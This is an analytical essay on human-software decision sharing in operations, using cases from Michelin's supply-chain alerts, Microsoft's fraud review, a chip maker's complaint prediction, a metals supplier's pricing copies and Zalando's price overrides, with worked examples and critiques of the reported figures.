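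Michelin's own later account is less dramatic. European Rubber Journal's *Can predict shortcomings in logistics as early as three weeks in advance* reports a presentation by Gilles Colas des Francs, who ran the company's AI programme. He described what appears to be the same system, fully rolled out in Europe for 4,000 products, and said it had raised service by eight points on the 10% of products that were hardest to manage. If those products make up 10% of sales, that adds 0.8 points to the overall service level. The same doubt about recovery also applies, because the eight-point gain is for the hardest products only.

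### Many specialists, no owner

When a Michelin inspection system called IRIS flags a possibly defective tyre, an operator makes the final decision and is accountable for it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Accelerating Manufacturing Innovation at Michelin With Data and AI*. No single person was accountable for a late delivery in the same way. Safety-stock specialists, forecasters and logistics planners each managed one part of the supply chain and shared responsibility for the result, and tyres could arrive late even when each of them did their own job properly.

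The planners also had few ways to respond. They could change a safety-stock target, but not the forecast for one tyre at one warehouse, because Michelin did not forecast at that level of detail. If changing the target is the only option, staff may add stock to cover up a forecasting fault that somebody else should fix.

The software was Michelin's first tool to give a quick view of everything affecting one tyre, and it led planners who had rarely met to hold regular meetings about it. The meetings helped them understand each other's work, but someone still needs to follow each alert until the tyre arrives or Michelin tells the customer it will be late. Michelin could send each alert to the department responsible for its main cause. That would not settle who handles alerts whose cause is unknown, or those where forecasters and factory staff blame each other.

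Companies still have this problem. The consultancy BCG (2026) lists unclear decision rights among the reasons some firms get little from advanced planning tools, and finds that planners still spend too much time on exceptions. *Flowr* (2026) describes a system for supermarket chains in which an AI agent ranks alerts by urgency and sends them to a supply chain manager with recommended actions. This makes the manager responsible for the alerts, but the manager also needs the authority to make a supplier or another department act on them.

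### When planners should step in

Michelin's rule took planners out of many individual decisions, and newer experiments suggest that this can have drawbacks. In a field experiment published in 2025, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, a chain of spare-parts shops let its merchants override the forecasts that went into its inventory software. Profits were 4.92% higher on average than with full automation. More accurate forecasts did not always bring higher profits, so a company that judges overrides only by accuracy could discourage profitable ones.

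In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people using automated tools in an inventory game also did better than the tools alone, but the players did not have to persuade a factory to change its schedule.

Planners may intervene too strongly if they expect a lot from AI. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, ran two laboratory experiments and analysed about 575,000 observations from a retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with AI. Managers made larger corrections when AI forecasts were poor than when traditional ones were equally poor, and smaller corrections as the software improved. These managers adjusted forecasts rather than responding to alerts, but Michelin's planners might react similarly because their filters left them with the less reliable alerts. Two of the researchers advise planners to step in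 when they know of a special event that the software does not account for, such as a strike at a supplier.

A planner's boss can create the opposite problem, where the planner follows every alert because that is the safest way to avoid blame. *OM Forum—Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*, a statement that draws on 42 researchers, practitioners and technology leaders, cites experiments in which managers were more likely to blame staff for rejecting AI advice, even when the staff were right.

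It is less clear how much explanations help. Michelin's planners liked the charts showing the causes of each alert, but the trial did not test whether the charts led them to choose better remedies. *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and heavy-tailed forecast errors* (2026) suggests that managers may be more willing to use safety-stock targets if they can trace how the software calculated them, but it does not test this either. *OM Forum—Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* reviews research showing that poor explanations make decisions feel easier without making them more accurate, while good ones can improve accuracy but sometimes take more effort to use.

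Successful interventions also make it harder to train the next version of the software. If planners prevent most of the failures that low stock would have caused, the new data will show low stock followed by on-time deliveries. Software trained on those data could stop warning about low stock. Gauthier Melançon and colleagues expected the model to need continual retraining as failures became rarer, and thought this would be one of the main challenges in keeping such systems useful. Michelin would have to record which interventions took effect, and have planners not act on a small random sample of alerts to see how many of the flagged tyres were late.

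## Ranking customer orders by risk at Microsoft and a chip maker

Michelin could test an alert by not acting on it and seeing whether the tyres were late, but a shop that rejects an order as fraudulent can't check whether it was right, because the sale never happens. Microsoft faces this problem in its online stores, where software scores each order for fraud and then either decides it or passes it to a reviewer. Nanduri, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Microsoft Uses Machine Learning and Optimization to Reduce E-Commerce Fraud*, describe the system they helped build and its results from 2016 to 2018. The case comes from online retail rather than manufacturing, but the paper sets out the rule for dividing work between software and staff in unusual detail.

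If someone uses a stolen card in a physical shop, the bank that issued the card bears the loss. If they use it online, the bank takes the money back from the merchant, usually with a fee. This is called a chargeback, and it happens only after the cardholder has disputed the payment, by which time the goods are gone.

### Keeping the score current

Fraudsters change their methods when a shop starts blocking them, so a fraud model goes out of date quickly. Microsoft considered retraining a single model on the latest 12 months of orders, but the older patterns would have outweighed a few weeks of new fraud. A model trained only on recent orders would not have learned those older patterns.

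The team therefore uses two models in sequence. Every week, it trains the long-term model on at least a year of orders with confirmed outcomes. That model's score is one input to a short-term model, which is trained on the most recent orders, including some that may still turn out to be fraudulent. Both use boosted decision trees, like Michelin's software, but with more than 1,000 inputs and up to 100 million records.

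Some inputs come from links between orders, such as a shared card, device or email address. One fraudster used 753 accounts and 591 cards or other means of payment. This fraud cost Microsoft $60,000 before the links helped the company block another $300,000.

Microsoft has separate models for businesses such as Xbox and its Azure cloud service, and converts all their scores to a common scale. An order with a score of 15% should have a 15% chance of being fraudulent, whichever model produced it. The scores need to be accurate probabilities because the next step multiplies them by amounts of money.

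### Accept, review or reject

The software approves an order, rejects it or marks it for review. An order marked for review goes to the bank first, so that no one is paid to examine a payment the bank has declined. The reviewer then looks at the order, the customer's past purchases and account activity, and sometimes information from other sources. The review takes two to six hours and costs between $3 and $20. Xbox orders get no manual review.

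The bank and the reviewer can both stop an order that the software has let through, but neither sees the orders it has rejected.

A simple example with invented figures shows how such a rule works. Suppose a good order earns 20 and a fraudulent one loses 100. A review costs 3, and the reviewer is right 90% of the time, for good and fraudulent orders alike. If p is the risk of fraud, the expected profits are

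accept = 20(1 − p) − 100p = 20 − 120p

review = 0.9 × 20(1 − p) − 0.1 × 100p − 3 = 15 − 28p

reject = 0

| Risk of fraud | Accept | Review | Reject | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.8 | 14.7 | 0 | Accept |
| 15% | 2.0 | 10.8 | 0 | Review |
| 70% | −64.0 | −4.6 | 0 | Reject |

Review is the best choice when the risk of fraud is between 5.4% and 53.6%. At 1%, the reviewer would do more harm by turning away good customers than she would prevent by catching fraud. At 70%, the few frauds she let through would cost more than the good orders she saved were worth.

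### Tired reviewers and long queues

That band depends heavily on how good the reviewers are. The table shows what happens when they get worse or there are too few of them.

| Reviewers | Risks at which to review |
|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 5.4% to 53.6% |
| Right 80% of the time | 8.3% to 36.1% |
| Right 60% of the time | 16.2% to 17.3% |
| Approve 97% of good orders, but also 40% of fraudulent ones | 5.9% to 27.6% |
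| Right 90% of the time, but with time only for reviews that gain at least 5 | 10.9% to 35.7% |

If tired reviewers are right only 80% of the time, an order with a 45% risk is no longer worth reviewing. Reviewing it would lose 3.2 on average, whereas a fresh reviewer would earn 2.4. At less than 59% accuracy, no order is worth reviewing. If tired reviewers tend to click "approve", this mainly lowers the upper limit of the band of risks worth reviewing, because most of the fraud is near the top of that band.

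When reviewers in this example are short of time, they should start with orders near a 17% risk and work outwards in both directions. Reviewing an order at 17% earns about 10 more than deciding without a reviewer, because accepting and rejecting it unreviewed would earn nearly the same. Reviewing an order with a 50% risk earns only 1 more than rejecting it. Starting with the riskiest orders and working down, as Michelin's planners did with their alerts, would therefore waste most of the reviewers' effort.

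The value of rejecting an order, set at zero here and in Microsoft's equations, may also be too high, because a good customer whose order is rejected may not come back. If losing that customer costs the shop another 20 in future profit, then even at a 70% risk, review (−5.2) is slightly better than rejection (−6).

### Allowing for the bank

Microsoft's rule is more complex because it also predicts the bank's decisions. For each score, the software estimates probabilities such as the chance that the bank will authorize a good order, or that the bank and the reviewer will both approve a fraudulent one. It puts these probabilities into equations much like the ones above.

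If the bank declines 40% of fraudulent orders and 10% of good ones, the shop should review orders with a risk between 7.9% and 63.4%. The lower limit rises because the bank stops some of the fraud at no cost to the shop. The upper limit rises because the shop pays for a review only if the bank has authorized the payment, and less fraud gets that far.

Banks also decline more of a merchant's good orders when it submits more fraudulent ones. Nanduri and colleagues report a correlation of about −0.98 between Microsoft's fraud rate and the rate at which banks authorized its payments. When chargebacks rose by one percentage point of the money submitted, authorizations fell by about 15 points. The rule therefore adds the expected profit from later orders to the profit from the current one.

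Taken at face value, the 15 points mean that the shop loses about 15 later sales for every extra fraud, if all orders are the same size. At 20 per sale, that could add 300 to the original loss of 100, and the review band in the simple example would drop to between 1.4% and 25.9%. To stay on good terms with the banks, the shop would then reject orders with a 30% risk, although seven in ten of them are good.

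A correlation from one company's records, even one close to −1, is weak support for such a drastic change. Both rates could have moved for other reasons. For example, Microsoft also started sending some banks its own risk scores, which it estimated raised American Express's acceptance rate by 0.3 points.

### What Microsoft gained

According to the paper, the new system reduced fraud losses by 0.52%, which saved $75 million. The 0.52% is almost certainly a share of sales, because if it were a share of fraud losses, Microsoft would have been losing over $14 billion to fraud. The 7.7 percentage point rise in bank acceptance fits this reading, since at 15 points of acceptance for each point of chargebacks, it corresponds to a fall in chargebacks of about 0.51 points.

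Wrongful rejections fell by 1.38 percentage points by value but only 0.36 by number of orders, so the improvement was mostly in expensive orders. Manual reviews fell from 550,000 to 240,000, a drop of 56%, but the paper gives 70%. It also estimates savings of at least $1.44 million at $3 a review, which would mean at least 480,000 fewer reviews, not 310,000. Both figures make more sense if the team was comparing the 240,000 with the 720,000 or more reviews a growing business would otherwise have needed.

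These results compare orders before and after the change, with no group left under the old rules, and cover only part of Microsoft's online sales. The team also had a product to sell, since Microsoft launched a preview of the system for other merchants in April 2019. I would not read much into the exact figures, but fraud and wrongful rejections fell together, which would not normally happen if the company had simply started rejecting more orders. Because fraudsters adapt, results that stop in 2018 are weak evidence of how well the same design would work in 2026.

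### Which customers will complain

More recent work comes from the chip industry, where the customer is another company and it is the supplier that sometimes cannot deliver a confirmed order as promised. Some customers complain when they hear this and others put up with it. Moder and Hoberg (2025), in *Predicting complaints in semiconductor order fulfilment with machine learning*, try to predict which changes to orders will lead to a complaint. Michelin's alerts predicted shortages, whereas this software predicts how customers will react to them.

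They used a large set of real orders from a global semiconductor manufacturer and found that boosted trees worked well. Customers whose orders the manufacturer had fulfilled well were less likely to complain. The study's abstract gives no accuracy figure, but ordinary accuracy would be as uninformative here as it is for rare defects.

Because complaints are rare, developers often change the mix of cases that the software learns from. *Enhancing quality 4.0 and reducing costs in lot-release process* describes a textile company's system for predicting complaints, whose developers added extra examples of complaints to the training data. This helps the software learn what complaints have in common, but it inflates the scores. If complaints make up 2% of real cases and half of the training cases, a score of 90% means an actual risk of only about 16%. Moder and Hoberg compared several sampling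 methods and cutoffs, and they recommend adjusting the cutoff before using such a model. A cutoff is enough for deciding which customers to phone, but a calculation like Microsoft's would need the actual risks.

Staff do not appear to have acted on the ranking. Moder and Hoberg describe their work as groundwork, and the abstract mentions no trial with planners. Kühne Logistics University's *Data-informed Decision Support when Order Fulfillment is at Risk* (2022), which announces a talk by Moder, says that he works closely with the chip maker Infineon and will apply his results there. Neither source shows that a planner ever moved an order because of a predicted complaint.

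### Rewarding the loudest customer

If planners did use the ranking, they could warn customers early or offer them a substitute, which harms nobody. But they could also give scarce chips to the customers most likely to complain, which would reward complaining.

Suppose two customers each buy €1 million of chips a year, and only one can have its order on time. The first complains about 60% of delays but would cut its orders by 1% if this one were late. The second complains about 5% of delays but would move 5% of its business to a competitor. A planner who followed the ranking would deliver the first customer's order on time, saving €10,000 in sales and losing €50,000.

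Customers would also notice that complaining works. A purchasing manager whose complaint brought the chips forward will complain again next time, and if the software uses past complaints as an input, her company moves further up the list. Customers who stay quiet wait longer. Dörrsam, Erdmann and Moder (2022), of Infineon, argue in *Increasing Supply Chain Robustness During Allocation in a Just-in-Time Supply Set-Up* that the supply chain is more robust when a supplier divides scarce capacity among its customers in a stable way. That would be hard to combine with a ranking that moves chips around whenever a customer seems likely to get angry.

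A better target would be lost sales, though these are harder to measure. McKinsey's *Right product, right time, right location* reports that one chip company's revenue fell by 28% in a year among customers who got at most 40% of their orders on time, and by 2% among those who got at least 80%. But the company may have neglected customers who were already buying less, so the falling sales may have partly caused the delays. *Multiyear Impact of Backorder Delays* uses a method designed to correct for a similar problem in retail, where the best customers are the most likely to run into delays. It finds that a delayed order reduces a customer's orders by 2.2% in the following year. That is much smaller than the 28% fall McKinsey reports, although shoppers and chip buyers may well behave differently.

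### The orders nobody hears about again

The chip maker would never learn whether a customer it had protected would have complained. Microsoft has the same gap in its data for every order it rejects. A chargeback will usually reveal that it approved a fraudulent order, but a customer whose good order is rejected may shop elsewhere without Microsoft learning of its mistake.

Microsoft reports a false-positive rate below 0.15% for sign-ups to its cloud service, measured by how many blocked accounts it later reactivated after customers complained. This leaves out wrongly blocked customers who gave up, so the true rate could be considerably higher.

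Reviewers fill part of the gap, but their mistakes go into the training data. Microsoft labels an order as fraudulent if it led to a chargeback or if a reviewer rejected it as fraud. Suppose the reviewer from the earlier example, who is right 90% of the time, checks 100 orders with a true risk of 50%. She correctly rejects 45 of the 50 fraudulent orders, and chargebacks reveal the other 5. She also rejects 5 good orders, which are labeled as fraud too, so the measured risk is 55%.

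In the example, the shop should review orders only up to a risk of 53.6%. Once the software has learned from these labels, it will therefore reject such orders outright, although they were still worth reviewing. Reviewers will then no longer see them and no chargebacks will arrive, so the data will contain nothing to correct the mistake. More careful reviewers would reduce the error, but a tired one who rejects whatever looks odd would increase it, and her record would look as if she had caught a lot of fraud that month.

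Nanduri and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They warn that a merchant that blocks almost all fraud will have few confirmed cases to learn from, which may make its later decisions worse. To address this, their rule takes account of delayed and incomplete information. However, their published equations include a value for keeping the banks happy but not for what Microsoft would learn by approving a doubtful order.

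A shop could learn this by approving a small random sample of the orders it would normally reject. Suppose it rejects 20,000 orders a year because the software puts their average risk at 70%. It approves 200 of them at random, and only 80 turn out to be fraudulent. The test costs 5,600, since the 120 good orders earn 2,400 and the 80 frauds lose 8,000. But the real risk now appears to be about 40%, and at that level a review earns 3.8 on average. Reviewing the next 20,000 such orders would bring in about 76,000, if the shop could find enough reviewers who were still right 90% of the time.

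## Price suggestions for salespeople at a metals supplier

A salesperson who quotes a price learns whether the customer accepts it, whereas Microsoft learns nothing more about many of the orders it rejects. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer studied price quotes at a US company that sells aluminium and a little steel to machine shops and small manufacturers. They built software that copies how each salesperson sets prices, then tested the effect of showing salespeople the prices their own copy produced.

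The company has no price list. It sells thousands of products, cuts many of them to size and buys metal at prices that keep changing, so a salesperson prices each line (one product in the customer's request) of each quote. Customers rarely haggle, and in over 99% of cases the final invoice matched the first quote. Between January 2016 and April 2017, 17 salespeople priced 139,869 lines in 67,851 quotes, and customers accepted 57% of the quotes.

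### Copying a salesperson

Each copy is a linear regression, which finds the weights on recorded facts that best reproduce the prices a person has charged. The company judges prices by their margin, the share of the price that remains after paying for the metal:

m = (p − c) / p

where p is the price per pound and c the cost per pound. For each salesperson separately, the regression is

log(m / (1 − m)) = α + ρ₁x₁ + ρ₂x₂ + … + error

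The x's are facts about the order and the customer, the ρ's are the weights this salesperson gives them, and α is a starting level for each customer. Since m / (1 − m) equals (p − c) / c, the copy predicts the markup over cost, and each fact raises or lowers that markup by a certain percentage.

The facts include the type of product, its cost, the weight of the order, whether it needs cutting, the day's metal price in London, how often the customer orders, and how often this salesperson handles that customer. In a version fitted to all the salespeople together, these facts and the customer's identity explained 67% of the variation. The coefficient on the logarithm of the order's weight was −0.469, so doubling the weight multiplies the markup by 2^−0.469, or about 0.72. At a typical cost of $1.40 a pound and a typical margin of 36%, metal sells for $2.19 a pound. If the order were twice as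 heavy, the price would be $1.97.

The regression learns what a salesperson charges rather than the price that would earn the most, because it does not use data on how customers responded to the quotes. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer preferred this approach partly because calculating the best price requires strong assumptions about demand, and partly because they thought salespeople would accept a model of themselves more readily than a black box.

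### Why a copy can beat the original

Psychologists call this method judgmental bootstrapping. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes it as turning an expert's rules into a model by regressing the expert's forecasts on the information the expert used. Armstrong reports three studies in which it improved companies' production decisions. *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing* (Karlinsky Shichor, 2018), the thesis behind the metals study, describes a 1971 experiment in which students predicted other students' grades from ten facts about each of them. A regression model of their predictions came closer to the real grades than the predictions themselves.

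That seems odd, because the regression used no information the students lacked. It can be explained by splitting a salesperson's price into three parts, which are her usual rule, adjustments for things the records leave out (such as a customer saying on the phone that he needs the metal tomorrow), and noise (such as her mood after a good morning). The regression keeps the rule and drops the other two. *Averaging Model Forecasts and Expert Forecasts* splits experts' forecasts in much the same way, into a bootstrapped equation and unobserved intuition.

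If the cost of a wrong price grows with the square of the error, and the noise is unrelated to the useful adjustments, then

salesperson's loss = (error in the rule)² + variance of the noise

copy's loss = (error in the rule)² + variance of the useful adjustments

Suppose the useful adjustments typically move a price by 10 cents a pound and the noise typically moves it by 15 cents. The second term is then 0.0225 (0.15 squared) for the salesperson and 0.01 (0.10 squared) for the copy, so the copy does better. If the noise were only 5 cents, the salesperson would do better. Errors in the rule affect both equally, so if she always undercharges an old friend, her copy will too.

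Salespeople have private information that a regression can leave out, unlike the students in the experiment with grades. The psychologist Paul Meehl illustrated this problem in 1954 with a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema but doesn't account for the leg he broke that day. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer point out that such cases may not be rare in sales, where urgent orders are common.

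They did find signs of noise. Salespeople charged lower margins after a day on which many customers had accepted, and this effect mostly disappeared when salespeople saw the copy's price. They also report that the copies' margins varied less than the salespeople's, but this is weak evidence of noise. A regression's predictions nearly always vary less than the data behind them, and would do so even if everything the regression left out were useful.

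### Eight days of suggestions

The company would not let the copies set prices by themselves, so the experiment tested them as advice. For eight business days, each salesperson first entered her own price for a quote. The system then gave the quote a 60% chance of receiving a suggestion. If it received one, she got an email that showed the copy's prices next to her own and explained that the copy's prices were based on her previous decisions. In one example from the thesis, a salesperson had priced an aluminium plate at $1,455.00 and her copy suggested $1,489.39. She could accept the suggestion, keep her price or edit it. For the other quotes, the email showed only her own prices, so she reviewed every quote again whether or not it came with a suggestion.

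| | No suggestion | Suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes | 837 | 1,238 |
| Lines | 1,729 | 2,413 |
| Lines where the salesperson moved towards the copy's price | 14.1% | 19.5% |
| Lines the customer accepted | 43.3% | 50.2% |
| Average gross profit per line | $94.16 | $105.11 |

Profit per line was $10.95 higher with suggestions, a gain of 11.6% (reported in the paper as 11%). The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.033), but the test compares how the lines rank by profit, not their average profits. The paper gives no confidence interval for the $10.95. If the same p-value applied to the averages, that interval would run from about $1 to $21.

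The thesis, which excluded slightly different lines, reports a gain of $9.53, or 10%. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2024) published the study under the same title in *Marketing Science*, which had put it online in 2023. Its abstract includes the 11% but no dollar figures, so the $10.95 comes only from the working paper.

The working paper also claims that the gain would be worth over $1.4 million a year, a figure Columbia Business School's *Robots vs. Humans* (2024) repeats. During the experiment, the suggestions brought in about $26,400 (2,413 × $10.95). Scaling that up from 8 business days to 250 gives only about $826,000. The $1.4 million assumes that every quote gets a suggestion:

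4,142 lines × $10.95 × 250 / 8 ≈ $1.42 million

That is a fair assumption if the company means to show suggestions on all quotes, but the eight days may have been busier than usual. At the rate of the earlier 16 months, the company would price about 105,000 lines a year in comparable quotes, and the gain would fall to $1.15 million. The rough interval of $1 to $21 matters much more, since it puts the yearly gain anywhere from about $0.1 million to $2.7 million. All these figures assume that salespeople respond to the emails in the tenth month as they did in the first week.

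The reason profits rose is less clear. Customers accepted more lines, while the profit on accepted lines was about the same. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer conclude that the suggestions moved prices closer to the copies', and that this helped most when the copy's price was lower than the salesperson's. But the copy's price was higher on 62% of the lines with a suggestion. Salespeople who saw the suggestion raised their price on 22.4% of these lines, compared with 16.9% of similar lines without one, and lowered it equally rarely in both groups. The higher prices should have led customers to accept slightly fewer of these lines, but they accepted more (51.1% against 45.6%), which accounts for about half of the overall rise in acceptance.

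Prices can hardly explain that half. A second opinion may have made salespeople more confident with customers, or the quotes with suggestions may have happened to involve keener buyers. Customers usually accept or refuse a whole quote, so chance could strongly affect the results from 2,075 quotes. The random assignment makes the gain in profit credible, but a longer trial would be needed to measure it and to test whether the copies' prices caused it.

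### Dividing the quotes on paper

Salespeople often ignored the suggestions, so the experiment could not show what would happen if the copies set the prices. Several told the researchers that the tool might suit their colleagues but that their own customers were different. *Sales Force Behavior, Pricing Information, and Pricing Decisions* (2015) similarly found that salespeople at a grocery distributor did not blindly adopt the price changes their software recommended.

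To estimate this, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer ran a simulation. They used 18 months of quotes to build a demand model, which estimates how likely a customer is to accept at any given price. They then calculated the expected profit on 11,621 later quotes, from the second half of 2016:

expected profit = (price − cost) × probability of acceptance at that price

| Who sets the price | Expected profit | Compared with salespeople |
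|---|---|---|
| Salespeople | $2,417,149 | – |
| Copies | $2,536,058 | +4.9% |
| Salesperson if far from the copy's price, otherwise the copy | $2,578,852 | +6.7% |
| Whichever a random forest chooses | $2,606,208 | +7.8% |

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built from the data in a slightly different way. Here it predicted from the recorded facts whether the salesperson or her copy would earn more on a quote, and assigned the quote accordingly. This is an allocation rule, like Microsoft's rule for sending orders to reviewers. It assigned 68% of the quotes to the copies and 32% to the salespeople.

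People tended to get quotes with many lines and quotes that were very light or very heavy. In a separate regression, the copies had their greatest advantage at about 380 pounds. In practice, people did better mostly when the metal was cheap. The paper says they did better at both unusually low and unusually high metal prices, but the turning point in the regression is about $7 a pound, and nine in ten lines cost less than $2.70.

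Columbia Business School also lists orders from new customers. That makes sense because a copy has no history for them, but the regression showed no clear effect of how recently or how often a customer had asked for quotes.

The random forest uses the same records as the copies, so it can't account for what a customer says on the phone. It will send an urgent request for 380 pounds of ordinary plate to the copy, and the salesperson will have no chance to act on what she heard. The rule in the third row of the table can catch such a case because it treats a large gap between her price and the copy's as a sign that she knows something. But she has to price every quote first, so the rule saves her no work.

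### A demand model that likes high prices

All the percentages in the table depend on a demand model in which customers barely react to price. An average quote in the simulation was $3.41 a pound, with an estimated 61% chance of acceptance. Raising that price by 10% would lower the chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, according to the published estimates. If the metal costs $1.82 a pound, the average in the earlier data, the increase would raise expected profit by about 20%.

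The model probably underestimates how many customers would go elsewhere if prices rose. If its estimate were right, the supplier could gain far more by adding 10% to every price than by any division of work in the table. Salespeople charge more when they can tell that a customer will pay, so high prices appear in the records to lose few sales. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer tried to correct for this by using differences in the cost of the metal, but the result suggests that some bias remains.

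A model like this favours whoever charges more. The random forest gave the copies 79% of the quotes on which their price was higher than the salesperson's, but only 50% of those on which it was lower. The researchers also built copies using random forests instead of linear models. These predicted salespeople's prices on new quotes more accurately than the linear copies did, but they charged less on average and earned 14% less in the simulation. If consistency were the main source of profit, the more accurate copies should not have done so much worse.

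The experiment and the simulation therefore support each other less than their similar percentages suggest. In the experiment, the gain came from customers accepting more often, whereas the simulation largely rewards higher prices. The researchers also adjusted the copies' prices for a rise in average margins during the six-month test, which a company using the copies could not have known in advance.

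Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer did not test the allocation rule on real customers. The supplier was adding the suggestions to its sales system permanently and was considering an online shop where the software would either show a price or tell the customer to call an agent. A trial could start by letting the copies price a random half of the quotes that the rule assigns to them. This would replace the demand model's estimates with customers' actual responses.

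### What the copies learn from commission

Salespeople at the supplier earn a salary plus a percentage of the gross profit they bring in each month. The percentage depends on whether they reach one of three personal targets, between $50,000 and $80,000, and on whether their branch reaches its target. A salesperson short of her target near the end of the month may cut prices to close a few more deals.

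In the last ten days of the month, salespeople who had not yet reached their target charged margins 0.4 percentage points lower than their copies did, and those who had passed it charged margins 0.5 points higher. Their average profit per quote was $170 before they reached the target and $206 after. The small difference in margins is consistent with targets affecting prices. Most of the $36 difference in profit may have another cause, since salespeople who have passed their target are having a good month, perhaps because they have good customers.

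The researchers left progress towards the target out of the regression so that the copies would not reproduce its effect on prices. A version that included it earned less in the simulation than the ordinary copies or the salespeople. But the old prices still reflect the target. Suppose a salesperson charges two points too little on half of her quotes because she is worried about her bonus. The regression has no variable that separates the two halves, so her copy charges one point too little on all of them, which removes the variation with the calendar but leaves the average price just as low.

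The company would have to deal with that through the commission. *Multi-dimensional Salesforce Contracts with Negotiated Prices* (Jindal, Kim and Newberry, 2024) uses data from a US retailer of durable goods to compare rewards for selling more with rewards for selling at higher prices. Setting the commission becomes harder if software takes over part of the pricing, because under the allocation rule a salesperson could miss her target when customers refuse prices she has never seen. *The impact of discriminatory pricing based on customer risk* (Amaral, Kolsarici and Nediak, 2023) compares central pricing with pricing by salespeople for loans sold through retailers, and works out the commission and the customer's price together. The metals simulation assumes that salespeople would behave as before.

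### When a copy learns from itself

A copy also goes out of date. Management asked for higher margins, and the supplier's average rose from 33% in early 2015 to 42% in late 2016. By then, the prices from a copy trained only on the earlier quotes would have been far too low. The company can retrain the copies on recent quotes, but once salespeople follow them, some of those quotes will use prices the copies suggested.

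Suppose a good salesperson would now add 60 cents to metal that costs a dollar, while her copy still adds 50. If she follows it on 70% of quotes, her new prices add 53 cents on average, so the retrained copy suggests 53. After n rounds of retraining, the copy is still too low by

10 × 0.7ⁿ cents

After two rounds it has closed only about half of the gap. At the supplier, where salespeople followed at most a fifth of the suggestions, the first round would close most of the gap. But under the allocation rule the copies price every routine quote, so for those quotes the 0.7 becomes 1 and the gap never closes.

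A partial remedy is to train new copies on the prices that salespeople enter before seeing the copy's price, as they did in the experiment. The copies would then not learn from their own prices. This works only if salespeople take the first price seriously, and someone who knows that a suggestion is coming may start to type in a rough number. First prices did not drift towards the copies' prices during the experiment, but eight days is too short for a habit to form. Nobody enters a first price for quotes that go straight to a copy, so the company would have to send a random few of those quotes to people.

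Prices that people set with a model's help may still be worth copying. *Improving out-of-population prediction* (Hardy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes model assistance as complementary to judgmental bootstrapping (training a model to copy people's judgments). But the paper studies prediction for a new population, not a model retrained each year on prices that its own advice influenced.

### Whose price is it?

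In the experiment, responsibility was fairly clear. The salesperson set a price, saw a suggested alternative and chose between the two, and she could keep her own price with one click. She could reasonably be expected to explain the price that reached the customer.

The email's statement that the suggestion came from her own decisions was only partly true. The researchers had chosen which facts the copy used, and the company had set a minimum of $30 a line for its most important customers and $150 for the least important. The email did not mention this or explain why the suggestion differed from her price. The copy was a linear regression, so the email could easily have given a reason, for example that the copy had taken 22 cents off because the order was heavy. A salesperson who accepts the copy's price without being given a reason, and then loses the customer, is in an awkward position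 because her manager can say that both prices were her judgement.

Under the allocation rule, the copies' prices may still follow her old habits, but whoever approved the rule should answer for them.

Copies can also price quotes for people who are away. One salesperson liked this because her colleagues were unwilling to take over her quotes, and she lost business whenever she was out of the office. Columbia Business School recommends it as a way to keep knowledge in a firm when staff go on leave. A colleague who accepts the copy's price would be answerable for it, but he may know too little about the customer to judge it. The thesis gives some reason for caution, because when the copies of two highly rated salespeople priced everyone's quotes in the simulation, they earned 5% and 14% less than the salespeople themselves.

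Newer systems go well beyond a regression, but there is little sign yet that they have transformed pricing between businesses. McKinsey's *B2B pricing* reports that generative AI and AI agents have so far produced limited value in this field, and that people still do most of the work of implementing prices. BCG's *Why AI in B2B Pricing Isn't Plug and Play* (2026) is more optimistic, predicting that agents will find patterns across thousands of subsets of the data and give more reliable recommendations. McKinsey's finding is more credible than BCG's prediction because both consultancies advise companies on pricing and may benefit from optimism about these tools.

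BCG also argues that insights from AI reduce the risk of pushback from other parts of the company. That is useful if the recommended price is right, but it may also discourage valid objections from a salesperson who has just spoken to the customer.

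## Managers overriding automatic prices at Zalando

Zalando, an online fashion retailer that sells in 25 countries, applies its software's prices unless a manager overrides them, whereas the metals supplier's suggested prices had no effect until a salesperson accepted them. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which Zalando blocked some of its managers' overrides and allowed others for comparison.

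In the period studied, overrides made up about 7% of daily price observations, 15% of revenue and 7% of profit. Overridden products therefore earned less than half as much profit per euro of revenue as the others. Managers may step in because a product is selling badly and stock is piling up, so the lower profit alone does not count against them.

### From forecast to price

Zalando orders much of its stock before the season and cannot reorder it, so discounts are an important way to avoid being left with unsold clothes. Each product starts at full price, and software later chooses a discount between 0% and 70% for each country.

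Every week, Zalando forecasts how many of each product customers would buy at 15 discount levels, from 0% to 70% in steps of 5 points. The forecast covers 14 countries and the next 26 weeks (Kunz, Birr and colleagues, 2023, *Deep Learning based Forecasting*). For a million products, that makes about 5.5 billion estimates (1,000,000 × 14 × 26 × 15). The developers made sure that a bigger discount can never lower the forecast. In past sales data, bigger discounts can appear to reduce demand, because the products with the deepest discounts are often the ones few people want.

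A second program, the optimiser, then picks the discount that should earn the most profit while meeting a revenue target. Guardrails limit the size of the discount and how much the price can change each week. If the limit were 10 percentage points a week, a coat at 10% off would need four weeks to reach 50%. Zalando chose these guardrails itself, because forecasts are less reliable for unusual prices and an optimiser tends to pick the price with the most overoptimistic forecast. Managers can go beyond the guardrails.

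### Approving thousands of prices at once

Category managers propose the overrides, usually once a week. Each knows one part of the range well, such as men's outdoor sportswear. They can lower the software's price but not raise it, and they set the same discount in every country.

Pricing managers then approve or reject the overrides for their country in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check only whether the overall discount level suits the country's business goals, probably because reading every price would take too long. At five seconds each, 3,000 prices would take more than four hours.

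This check can stop a batch that is too generous overall, but it can't show whether each product has the right discount. If a category manager pasted a column of discounts one row too low, nearly every product would get its neighbour's discount, but the average would hardly change.

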